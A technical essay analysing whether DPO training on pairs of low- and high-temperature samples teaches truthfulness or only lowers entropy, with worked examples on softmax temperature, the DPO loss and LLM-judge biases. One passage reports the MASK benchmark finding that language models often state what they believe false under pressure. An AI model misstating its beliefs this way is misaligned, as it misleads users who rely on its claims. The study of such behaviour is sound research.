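# Does Preference Data Contrasting Low- and High-Temperature Samples Teach Truthfulness or Only Lower Entropy?

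## Temperature, entropy, preference pairs and the meanings of truthfulness

Temperature-contrasted preference data are training data for language models in which each item holds a prompt and two answers from the same model. One answer is sampled at a low temperature, a sampler setting that makes the model favour its most likely words, and the other at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The low-temperature answer is labelled "chosen" and the high-temperature answer "rejected". A training algorithm then pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

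The preference label records only which answer was sampled at the lower temperature, not whether either answer is true. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" at low temperature and "Sydney" at high temperature. Training on this pair rewards the true answer. But if the model has learned from careless writing about Australia to favor "Sydney", its low-temperature answer is "Sydney", a differing high-temperature answer may well be "Canberra", and the same procedure rewards the mistake.

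Training on many such pairs is meant to teach the model a general ability to distinguish truth from error, but it may only shift probability towards outputs that were already likely, a change known as sharpening. Distinguishing these outcomes requires careful terms, because a model can become more confident, more accurate or more honest, and none of these changes guarantees another.

### How temperature changes the choice of words

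A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe what happens at a single step. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

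pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same expression gives the probability of each possible state of a system. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) cites a 1985 paper by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski for the parameter and gives its typical range as 0 to 2.

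Hydari and Iqbal work through an example of a customer-support system with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively. The probability of looking up the order is 0.64 at T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.45 at T = 2. The probability of denying the request rises from about one in a thousand at T = 0.5 to about one in thirteen at T = 2.

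The ranking of the four moves is the same at all three settings because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces the same text whatever the temperature. (Software that offers "temperature zero" usually switches to greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.) *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that temperature "does not change what the model knows". For example, a model that ranks Sydney above Canberra as its next word does so at every temperature.

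Greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete text. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is "The" with probability 0.6 or "It" with probability 0.4. Two equally likely continuations follow "The", while one continuation of "It" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and ends with a text of probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although the best text beginning with "It" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility* (2024) presents beam search as a remedy for the shortcomings of greedy decoding. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends them all and returns the most probable complete text it has found. If it kept two partial texts here, it would find the more probable answer.

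Temperature preserves the ranking of possible next tokens but can change the ranking of whole answers, because a sampler applies it separately at each token. In the same example at T = 0.5, the probability of the most probable text beginning with "It" drops to 0.30, while that of each text beginning with "The" rises to 0.35, which reverses their order. Lowering the temperature therefore moves sampling towards the greedy text, which may not be the modal answer, the one to which the model gives the highest probability overall.

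### Entropy and a three-answer example

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. With n possible outcomes, entropy ranges from zero when one is certain to ln n when all are equally likely.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers to a question, A, B and C. For now, we treat each answer as if it were a single token. The entropy is 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three outcomes. We can change the temperature using only these probabilities, because raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one is equivalent to dividing the logits by T, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum,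 0.38, gives the third row below.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is true. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the share of true answers from 50 to 66 per cent if A is true, but lowers it from 30 to 24 per cent if B is true.

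For a single choice of this sort, Mattei and Loureiro prove that entropy and most other reasonable measures of spread never fall as temperature rises. They also recall an older result, which assumes there is a single most likely option. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the closest to the original is the original at a different temperature. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Cooling is therefore the smallest change that lowers entropy to a chosen level, and it adds no other information.

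Lowering the temperature can, however, raise the entropy of whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model whose first token is almost a coin toss, 51 to 49. The second token is also almost a coin toss if the first was the more likely one, and nearly certain otherwise. A lower temperature makes the more likely first token more frequent, so the second token is uncertain more often. In their example, the entropy of the whole text rises from 1.05 nats at T = 0.5 to 1.08 at T = 0.1. They leave open whether the effect matters in real language models, but it means that a low temperature alone does not prove that the resulting texts have low entropy.

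### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

In ordinary preference training somebody compares the two answers in a pair. That used to be a person. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in most of the popular datasets a strong model now does the rating. To turn such comparisons into something a model can learn from, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

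σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a text a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. No judge compares the texts in temperature-contrasted pairs, so the scores that best explain the labels are those that best predict which temperature a text came from. Whether those scores also track truth depends on how temperature and truth are related in the data.

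The older way to use the scores has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to earn high reward without straying too far from where it began. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, serves as the yardstick for straying, and a setting called β (beta) fixes the price of each unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, exploited the fact that this problem has an exact solution. If π₀ is the reference model, the best trained model π gives each answer y a probability proportional to

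π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

A one-point advantage in score thus multiplies an answer's odds against another by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a smaller β lets the model move further.

Turning the equation round expresses the score through the models themselves: r(y) equals β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In a comparison of two answers that term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which needs no reward model:

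loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

At the start of training π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair. The loss measures change relative to the reference model, so it doesn't matter whether the chosen answer was nearly certain or very improbable beforehand. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. At β = 1 the loss drops to 0.22. At β = 0.1 it drops only to 0.63, which leaves much more loss for further training to reduce. The loss also constrains only the gap between the two answers. Lambert points out that in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, and that the effect on answers outside the pair is poorly understood.

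Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to describe the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers. In the three-answer example, let A be that misconception and B the truth. A judge who knows the subject can label B as chosen and A as rejected, and the loss will then raise the probability of B relative to A. A label based on temperature does not use that knowledge, and the low-temperature sampler that supplies the chosen answers produces A 66 per cent of the time.

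### Truthfulness and its neighbours

Truthfulness here means how often a model's assertions are true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a single answer as truthful if and only if it gives the actual value of the thing in question, regardless of what goes on inside the model. For example, a model that doesn't know on which weekday a treaty was signed, but replies "It was a Tuesday", has given a truthful answer if the day was a Tuesday.

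A model is honest when its assertions match what it internally represents as true or likely. A model whose training data contained a reference book with a wrong birth year might give that year every time, however the question is phrased. The answer is false, but nothing suggests that the model represents a different year as correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes this as incompetence and reserves dishonesty for stating what the model assesses to be false. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee that its statements are true.

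Friedl and colleagues define honesty narrowly. An answer is honest if it names the value to which the system assigns the highest probability, however small the margin. "It was a Tuesday" is therefore honest even if the model rates Tuesday only slightly more probable than any other day. The flat wording still conveys a confidence that the model does not have.

Measuring honesty requires a way to find out what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask about a fact in neutral terms three times, check that the answers agree, and treat the stable answer as the model's belief. They then raise the same fact in a setting that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as drafting a press statement, and compare what it says with that belief. None of the models with reported honesty rates was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Among 27 models,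 those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before and the test applies deliberate pressure, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The correlations are more useful, because their opposite signs mean that a gain in factual accuracy cannot be treated as a gain in honesty.

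Some papers don't separate honesty from truthfulness. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is factually accurate, so its definition includes truthfulness. A paper that reports "more honest" models may therefore have measured only whether their answers were correct.

Faithfulness is a relation between an output and a supplied source text. If a newspaper article gets the result of an election wrong and a model summarizes it accurately, the summary is faithful but false. A summary can also be true but unfaithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article that reports on a London mayoral election without mentioning the year. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct. In the paper's material, over 90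 per cent of the details with no basis in the source were wrong. Even so, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that annotators who label by faithfulness will count true additions as hallucinations. Results about faithfulness are therefore indirect evidence about truthfulness, and better evidence when the sources are reliable.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on each of a thousand questions, and 500 of those answers are right, the model is calibrated on them. If it gave the same answers a probability of 0.66, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 0.16. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes this difference as calibration error. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot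 be calibrated.

A model can become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported this pattern in the image and text classifiers of the time and recommended temperature scaling as the remedy. A developer picks the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the known answers to a set of questions. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. The chosen temperature carries information about truth because it depends on the known answers. In temperature-contrasted training, developers fix the two temperatures in advance, and the training uses no known answers. Mattei and Loureiro add that calibration has two senses for language models, one for predicting the next token and one for answering questions. Only the second bears on whether a model's confidence in its claims is deserved.

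Expressed uncertainty is the doubt a reply conveys through its wording, for example with a hedge, a stated percentage or an "I don't know". It can differ from the model's internal probabilities. A model that gives Sydney 0.5, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.2 may still print "The capital is Sydney" without a hedge. The reply "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain" is true and hedged. The hedge is appropriate if the model gives Canberra 0.6, but it understates the model's confidence if the probability is 0.99. In *Truthful AI*, a statement that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true may still be unacceptable if its phrasing suggests much more confidence than is warranted, and a falsehood is less severe if the speaker notes the uncertainty.

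### Variety of wording and variety of claims

Samples from one model can vary in their wording, which is lexical variety, or in the claims they make, which is semantic variety. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" all make the same claim, while "Sydney" makes a different one. Hydari and Iqbal draw a related distinction between a chatbot that rephrases its answer and an agent that takes a different action. Semantic entropy measures semantic variety by grouping paraphrases together and computing the entropy over the groups.

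Ordinary entropy mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording, and cooling acts on texts regardless of their meaning. In the example of the three answers, if A's probability of 0.5 is spread evenly over five wordings at 0.1 each, while B (0.3) and C (0.2) have one wording each, the semantic entropy is still 1.03 nats, but the entropy over texts is 1.83 nats. A is still the most probable claim, but B is now the most probable text, so a perfect beam search would return B.

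Cooling the distribution over complete texts to T = 0.5 lowers the combined probability of the five wordings of A to 0.28, raises B to 0.50 and brings C to 0.22. Entropy over texts drops from 1.83 to 1.48 nats, while semantic entropy barely changes, from 1.03 to 1.04. The model's wording has become more predictable, but its factual claims have not. Its most frequent claim has changed from A to B only because A's probability was split among more wordings.

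## How the pairs are made and the argument for using them

Developers use temperature in two ways when they build preference data. In temperature-labelled recipes, the sampling temperature decides which answer counts as chosen, and nobody compares the answers. In judge-labelled recipes, temperature only makes the two answers differ, and a person, a reward model or a language model then picks the better one. The concern that training only lowers entropy applies most directly to temperature-labelled recipes, but it also applies to judge-labelled ones if the judge tends to prefer the lower-temperature answer.

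### Decoding method as the label

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of making preference pairs without a judge. In its method, MPO, a model summarizes each document twice, and the beam search summary becomes the chosen answer while the temperature-sampled summary becomes the rejected one. The pairs contrast two decoding methods rather than two temperatures, but they still treat text close to the model's most probable output as better than more random text.

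The argument for these pairs is based on earlier experiments in which beam search gave the most faithful summaries and random sampling made them less faithful. The alternatives, human comparisons and automatic metrics, also have drawbacks. People who compare summaries often overlook factual errors, and a model trained to score well on an imperfect metric may learn to exploit its flaws. The second drawback also applies to MPO, because it trains the model to prefer one decoding method's output, and decoding method is an imperfect stand-in for faithfulness too.

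*Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) uses a related method for translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates a set of candidate translations and ranks them by their average similarity to the others. The preference pairs come from this ranking, so no human has to label them. The ranking also comes from the model's own distribution, but it favours candidates that agree with each other. A claim that the model phrases in five different ways can therefore rank above a less common claim that it always phrases the same way.

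Few other recipes use temperature or decoding method as the label, and this includes recipes for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Re-Align* (2025) lists the usual ways to make pairs for these models: altering correct answers, corrupting the images, or refining answers to use as the chosen ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), the model inserts errors into its own answer to make the rejected one. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) has a judge compare the model's own answers with the image. Direct evidence about temperature as a label therefore comes mainly from MPO.

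### Temperature as a source of variety

Many judge-labelled recipes do not vary the temperature. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese model family, describes sampling four answers to each prompt at T = 1. A judge model scores most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the best and worst answers form a pair. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) does vary the temperature, drawing five candidates from four models at temperatures between 0.25 and 1. The largest model has the lowest temperature, so if the lowest-temperature answers were the best, the reason might be model size rather than temperature.

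*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from almost the same contrast as MPO. A vision-language model gives one answer by greedy decoding and another by temperature sampling. The same model then compares both with a reference answer from its training data on objects, their attributes and the relations between them. If the sampled answer describes the image better, it can become the chosen answer.

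NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, a page of documentation for the company's Nemotron models, contains a configuration that uses two temperatures. One model answers each prompt twice, once at T = 0.9 and once at T = 0.3. Comments in the file call the first version "creative" and the second "precise". The program then asks a judge which answer is "more helpful and correct", and records the winner as chosen and the loser as rejected. NVIDIA suggests widening the temperature gap if the judge returns many ties or unexpected results, because the judge performs better when the answers differ clearly in quality. (The required output format allows only "A" or "B", so a judge that finds the answers equally good still has to pick one.)

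A judge can add information that the temperatures don't provide. The earlier model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose each pair has one answer sampled at T = 0.5 and another at T = 2. If A is true, exactly one of the two answers is true in 53 per cent of pairs, and the colder answer is the true one in 73 per cent of those. If B is true, the colder answer is the true one in only 40 per cent of the pairs with exactly one true answer. A judge who recognizes the true answer nine times out of ten would label 90 per cent of such pairs correctly in either case.

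### How a judge can bring the temperature label back

That advantage shrinks if the judge's choices follow temperature for some other reason. NVIDIA's configuration always shows the judge the high-temperature answer first and the low-temperature answer second. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that the order of two answers can change which one a language model prefers. A judge that favors the second answer would therefore favor the low-temperature one. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) avoids this problem by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the scores.

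The judge may also prefer text it finds predictable. The standard measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's words. Wataoka and colleagues took conversations in which people had compared answers from two different models, and asked language models to judge the same answers. At first they could compute perplexities for six of the judges, and four of those favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. They later found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For most of the judges, it made little difference who had written the answer.

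In NVIDIA's configuration, the judge is the same model that wrote both answers. Sampling at T = 0.3 favours words that the model considers likely, so the low-temperature answer will usually have the lower perplexity for the judge. If the judge always picked the answer with the lower perplexity, its labels would be nearly the same as labels based on temperature alone.

The evidence for such a strong effect is limited. Wataoka and colleagues compared answers from different models, not answers from one model at two temperatures. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between differences in perplexity and a judge's preferences when the answers could be in different languages. Two other papers cast doubt on perplexity as the explanation for judges' preference for their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*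 (2026) found that judges still favoured their own outputs among low-perplexity texts, clearly on a coding test but barely on a medical one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the judges' selections and each judge's severity. Perplexity probably influences some judges without determining their choices. A developer can check by comparing how often the cold answer wins on questions with known answers with how often it should win.

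A judge may also reward confident wording, which is different from low perplexity. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* that preference training can reinforce hallucinations when judgments reward fluency and confidence over correctness. Whether rewarding confidence favours cold answers depends on the model. If its most likely reply is "The capital is Sydney", lowering the temperature makes that reply more common, and a judge who rewards confidence will tend to choose the cold answer. But if the model usually begins with "I think", lowering the temperature makes the hedge more common, and the same judge may prefer the hot answer.

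### How far apart the answers should be

A wide temperature gap makes the judge's task easier, but the model may learn less from an easy comparison. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an idea from search engines, which learn more from a "hard negative", a wrong result that resembles a right one, than from an obviously irrelevant result.

In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The chosen answer was always correct, and they varied only the rejected one. It could be:

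- a reply to an unrelated prompt;
- an answer to a different mathematics problem;
- a wrong answer to the right problem, sampled at T = 1;
- a wrong answer to the right problem, sampled at T = 0.7.

The trained model did better with each step down this list. Wrong answers sampled at the lower temperature were the most useful.

In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained two models on general instructions for three rounds, using a reward model to supply the labels. Lowering the sampling temperature again improved results, but only down to about 1 for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Gemma2-2B. Below that, a model's answers to the same prompt became almost identical, so the chosen and rejected answers were hard to tell apart, and performance fell. Other models may have different thresholds.

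Other results also suggest that an intermediate difference between the two answers works best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selected seven answers to each prompt, ranging from the lowest reward score to the highest, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. Models learned little from pairs with tiny differences in score, but using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one did not work best either. Wang and colleagues, however, got better results by sampling at higher temperatures, and attributed the gain to a wider gap between the answers. One of their two answers always came from greedy decoding, so raising the temperature for the other increased the contrast, whereas the second experiment by Jin and colleagues sampled both answers at the same temperature.

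These findings do not carry over directly to temperature-labelled data, because all three papers used a reward model, a critic or known answers to decide which answer was better. The most useful rejected answer in the mathematics experiment was a wrong answer sampled at a low temperature. Labelling by temperature would make that answer the chosen one whenever the other answer came from a higher temperature. Narrowing the temperature gap also weakens the label, and if both answers come from T = 0.7, there is no colder one to choose. Widening the gap makes the label clearer but adds odd words and broken sentences to the rejected answers, and a model can learn to avoid these without learning any facts.

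### The case for truthfulness

The argument that temperature-labelled pairs teach a model to be truthful has four premises:

1. Colder samples are truer: answers sampled at the lower temperature are true more often than answers sampled at the higher one.
2. The loss picks up truth and not merely likelihood. The model learns to favour true answers, rather than answers that were already probable.
3. What the model learns carries over to questions outside the training data.
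4. Calibration and honesty do not suffer.

The received view is that colder samples are truer. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, describe it as known that lower temperatures give more factually accurate answers and higher ones more creative answers. Their method trains an added layer to select a temperature for each prompt or token, using preferences between answers rather than assuming that colder is better. It beat every fixed temperature across a range of tasks. Colder samples can also be truer on average but wrong more often on particular questions. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) shows a vision-language model for which the most probable token is a hallucination and the correct token, "2", is less likely, so greedy decoding would produce the error every time.

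Even if low-temperature answers are truer, the loss may reward another difference between them and high-temperature answers, which contain more unusual words, grammatical slips and changes of subject. These differences can appear in any pair, but truth can distinguish the answers only when exactly one is true. In the three-answer example with A true, 47 per cent of pairs do not meet that condition. The labels do not require the model to learn to avoid false claims, though it might do so while learning to avoid careless text if fluency and truth depend on related abilities.

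Even when preference labels concern facts, training on them may not transfer to new questions. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2025) tested models after several kinds of preference training for factuality. On datasets unlike the training data, the models' factuality improved only slightly or got worse. Temperature labels contain less information about facts, so there is little reason to expect training on them to transfer better.

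Calibration and honesty need a separate premise because a gain in accuracy guarantees neither.

### The case that only entropy falls

The rival hypothesis is that training only lowers the entropy of the model's outputs. On this view, the model learns to imitate its own low-temperature samples, but it learns no new facts and gets no better at recognizing its mistakes.

This can still look like a gain in truthfulness. Suppose the model in the three-answer example gives the same probabilities on every question in a test, and A is true on 70 per cent of them and B on the rest. Sampling at T = 1 gives a true answer 44 per cent of the time. If training changes the probabilities to those that T = 0.5 would have given, sampling at T = 1 gives a true answer 53 per cent of the time. But the untrained model would also have scored 53 per cent at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding gives 70 per cent before and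 after training. On the questions where B is true, the trained model is right less often than before.

Self-training offers some indirect support. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), a model trained on its own reasoning, using majority votes among its answers in place of known solutions. The best temperature for sampling several lines of reasoning rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 afterwards, which the paper attributes to a fall in the entropy of the model's outputs. The model seems to have needed a higher temperature to produce the same useful variety. This does not show that only entropy changed.

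*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a step of DPO training does not change the probability of a good answer outside the range of the preference data. So if a model never samples the true answer at either temperature, the pairs contain nothing that would raise that answer's probability.

The two hypotheses therefore predict different results on questions where the model's most likely answer is false. If training teaches truthfulness, the true answer should become more likely on at least some of these questions, including new ones. If it only lowers entropy, the false answer should become more likely.

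## What a preference loss learns from two temperatures

The argument for temperature-labelled pairs works only if the loss favours true answers, not just likely ones. For an idealized model, algebra shows that once the two temperatures are fixed, the reward that best predicts the labels depends only on the probability the model already gave each answer. Real networks depart from this ideal, so the loss may still favour true answers to some extent.

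### The reward that best predicts the label

Call the distribution of chosen answers P and that of rejected answers Q. Take a pair with two different answers, y₁ and y₂, and cover up the label. Either y₁ came from P and y₂ from Q, which has probability P(y₁)Q(y₂), or it was the other way round, which has probability P(y₂)Q(y₁). By Bayes' rule, the probability that y₁ is the chosen answer is

P(y₁)Q(y₂) / [P(y₁)Q(y₂) + P(y₂)Q(y₁)]

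Dividing every term by Q(y₁)Q(y₂) leaves only the ratios P/Q, and the expression becomes

σ( log[P(y₁)/Q(y₁)] − log[P(y₂)/Q(y₂)] )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward r(y) = log[P(y)/Q(y)]. The formula is an assumption for human judges, but it holds exactly here. A preference loss is lowest when the predicted probability for each pair matches how often the first response is labeled as preferred. With enough pairs, the log-ratio is therefore the reward that minimizes the loss, up to a constant that cancels in every comparison.

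Now let P and Q be one model at two temperatures, and let each answer be a single choice, as in the three-answer example. If p(y) is the model's own probability at T = 1, the log-ratio is

r(y) = (1/T_low − 1/T_high) × log p(y) + constant

The bracket is positive, so the reward rises with the answer's probability. The formula doesn't depend on anything else about the answer, including whether it is true.

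With T_low = 0.5 and T_high = 1, the bracket equals 1. Among pairs that contain both A (probability 0.5) and B (0.3), A is the chosen answer in 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5 per cent. These pairs would be the same if B were the true answer. In 42 per cent of all pairs, the two samplers return the same answer. Those pairs provide no training signal because the two terms in the DPO loss cancel.

### From the reward to the trained model

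Putting the log-ratio into the formula for DPO's ideal result, with π₀ again as the reference model, gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)]^(1/β)

If the reference model also wrote the answers, this simplifies for single choices to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^k, with k = 1 + (1/T_low − 1/T_high) / β

Raising probabilities to the power k is the same as sampling at temperature 1/k. Sampling the ideal trained model at T = 1 is therefore the same as sampling the untrained model at T = 1/k. For T_low = 0.5 and T_high = 1, the three answers end up as follows.

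| β | Effective temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |

If A is true, training appears to make the model much more truthful, but if B is true, the model's share of true answers falls from 30 per cent to 24, 17 and finally 0.4 per cent. Training never changes the order of the three answers. In the earlier test, where A is true on 70 per cent of the questions and B on the rest, accuracy at T = 1 rises to 60 per cent at β = 0.5 and to just under 70 per cent at β = 0.1, but it can't exceed the 70 per cent that the untrained model scores with greedy decoding.

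The gap between the inverses of the temperatures matters, not the gap between the temperatures themselves. For temperatures of 0.5 and 1, the inverse gap is 1. Raising the higher temperature without limit only brings the gap toward 2, while lowering the lower one to 0.25 increases it to 3. NVIDIA's configuration samples at 0.3 and 0.9. If a developer labelled those answers by temperature instead of using a judge, the gap would be 2.2, and at β = 0.1 the effective temperature would be about 0.04.

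Values of β this small are common. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, note that two well-known projects used 0.1. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on answer pairs scored by GPT-4 and got the best results at 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other. At 0.005, the first model's results got worse and the second produced degenerate text. With temperature labels from 0.5 and 1, a β of 0.01 would make k equal to 101, and sampling would be almost the same as greedy decoding.

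Liu and colleagues wanted a small β because their preference labels often contradicted the model's own ranking of answers. Before training, one of their models gave the better answer the higher probability in only 44 per cent of held-out pairs. Training raised this to 50 per cent at β = 0.1 and 61 per cent at β = 0.01, because the smaller β gave the labels enough weight to overturn the model's ranking. This reason does not apply to temperature labels, which agree with the model's ranking on average, so a small β only exaggerates that ranking.

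Suppose instead that a judge who knows the subject picks the true answer, B, over A nine times out of ten. The best-fitting reward then scores B higher than A by log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 1 this multiplies B's odds against A by nine, from 0.6 to 5.4, so B becomes the more likely answer. In a single-choice model, contrasting samples from two temperatures cannot produce this reversal for any β or any T_low below T_high.

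### A test with 32 meaningless classes

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reached the same log-ratio from a more general question: what must preference labels encode for DPO to arrive at a given target? They considered chosen answers sampled from the reference model and rejected answers sampled from some other distribution. Their theorem requires that

reference / rejected ∝ (target / reference)^β

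Under this condition, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with reward β log(target / reference), and DPO's own form of reward leads to the target. The difference between the rejected distribution and the reference must be in the same direction as the difference between the reference and the target. Won and colleagues also proved the converse, that for a given reference, target and β, only one distribution of rejected answers gives this result.

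They tested the theorem on a toy model with 32 classes and no text. They drew the reference logits from a normal distribution. The target logits were the reference logits divided by a number τ, and the rejected logits were twice the reference logits minus the target logits, which satisfies the condition at β = 1. They then sampled pairs, trained on them with DPO and four other losses, and measured each result's distance from the target. DPO came closest across the values of τ they tried.

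Every distribution in this experiment is a rescaling of the same logits, so the experiment is equivalent to a temperature contrast. If the rejected answers are sampled at T = 2, their logits are half those of the reference. The target logits must then be 1.5 times those of the reference, which corresponds to a temperature of 2/3. The formula for k also gives 1 + (1 − 1/2)/1 = 1.5. In the three-answer example, this contrast moves the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.58, B from 0.30 to 0.27 and C from 0.20 to 0.15.

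The paper's main plot uses τ = 4, which reverses the contrast. The rejected logits are 1.75 times the reference logits, so the rejected answers have a temperature of about 0.57 and are colder than the chosen ones. DPO recovered the target and made the model's distribution flatter. The loss doesn't inherently favor cold answers, and the labels determine whether it sharpens or flattens the model.

Won and colleagues describe what the labels convey as information about a hypothetical property of texts, such as mathematical correctness. They treat the target as the reference model conditioned on its text having this property. They prove that a suitable property exists for any reference and target that give every text some probability, but the proof doesn't require the property to concern the world. For the contrast between T = 1 and T = 2, the chance that a text has the property is proportional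 to the square root of its probability under the reference model. The labels therefore convey information in the formal sense, but all of it comes from the model's own probabilities.

Ordinary preference data seem to behave differently. For UltraFeedback, a set of answers scored by GPT-4, Won and colleagues estimated that the distribution implied by the preferences has an entropy of 464 to 696 nats, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model. They argue informally that high-entropy preferences like these flatten a model's distribution and low-entropy ones sharpen it, and they found that the chosen answers became less probable during training. This rule does not always hold. In the three-answer example, the contrast between T = 1 and T = 2 implies a distribution with an entropy of 1.08 nats, more than the reference model's 1.03, yet training lowers the model's entropy to 0.95.

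### Whole texts

A real answer has many tokens, and the sampler applies the temperature to each of them. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the resulting probability of a whole text y with n tokens:

p(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

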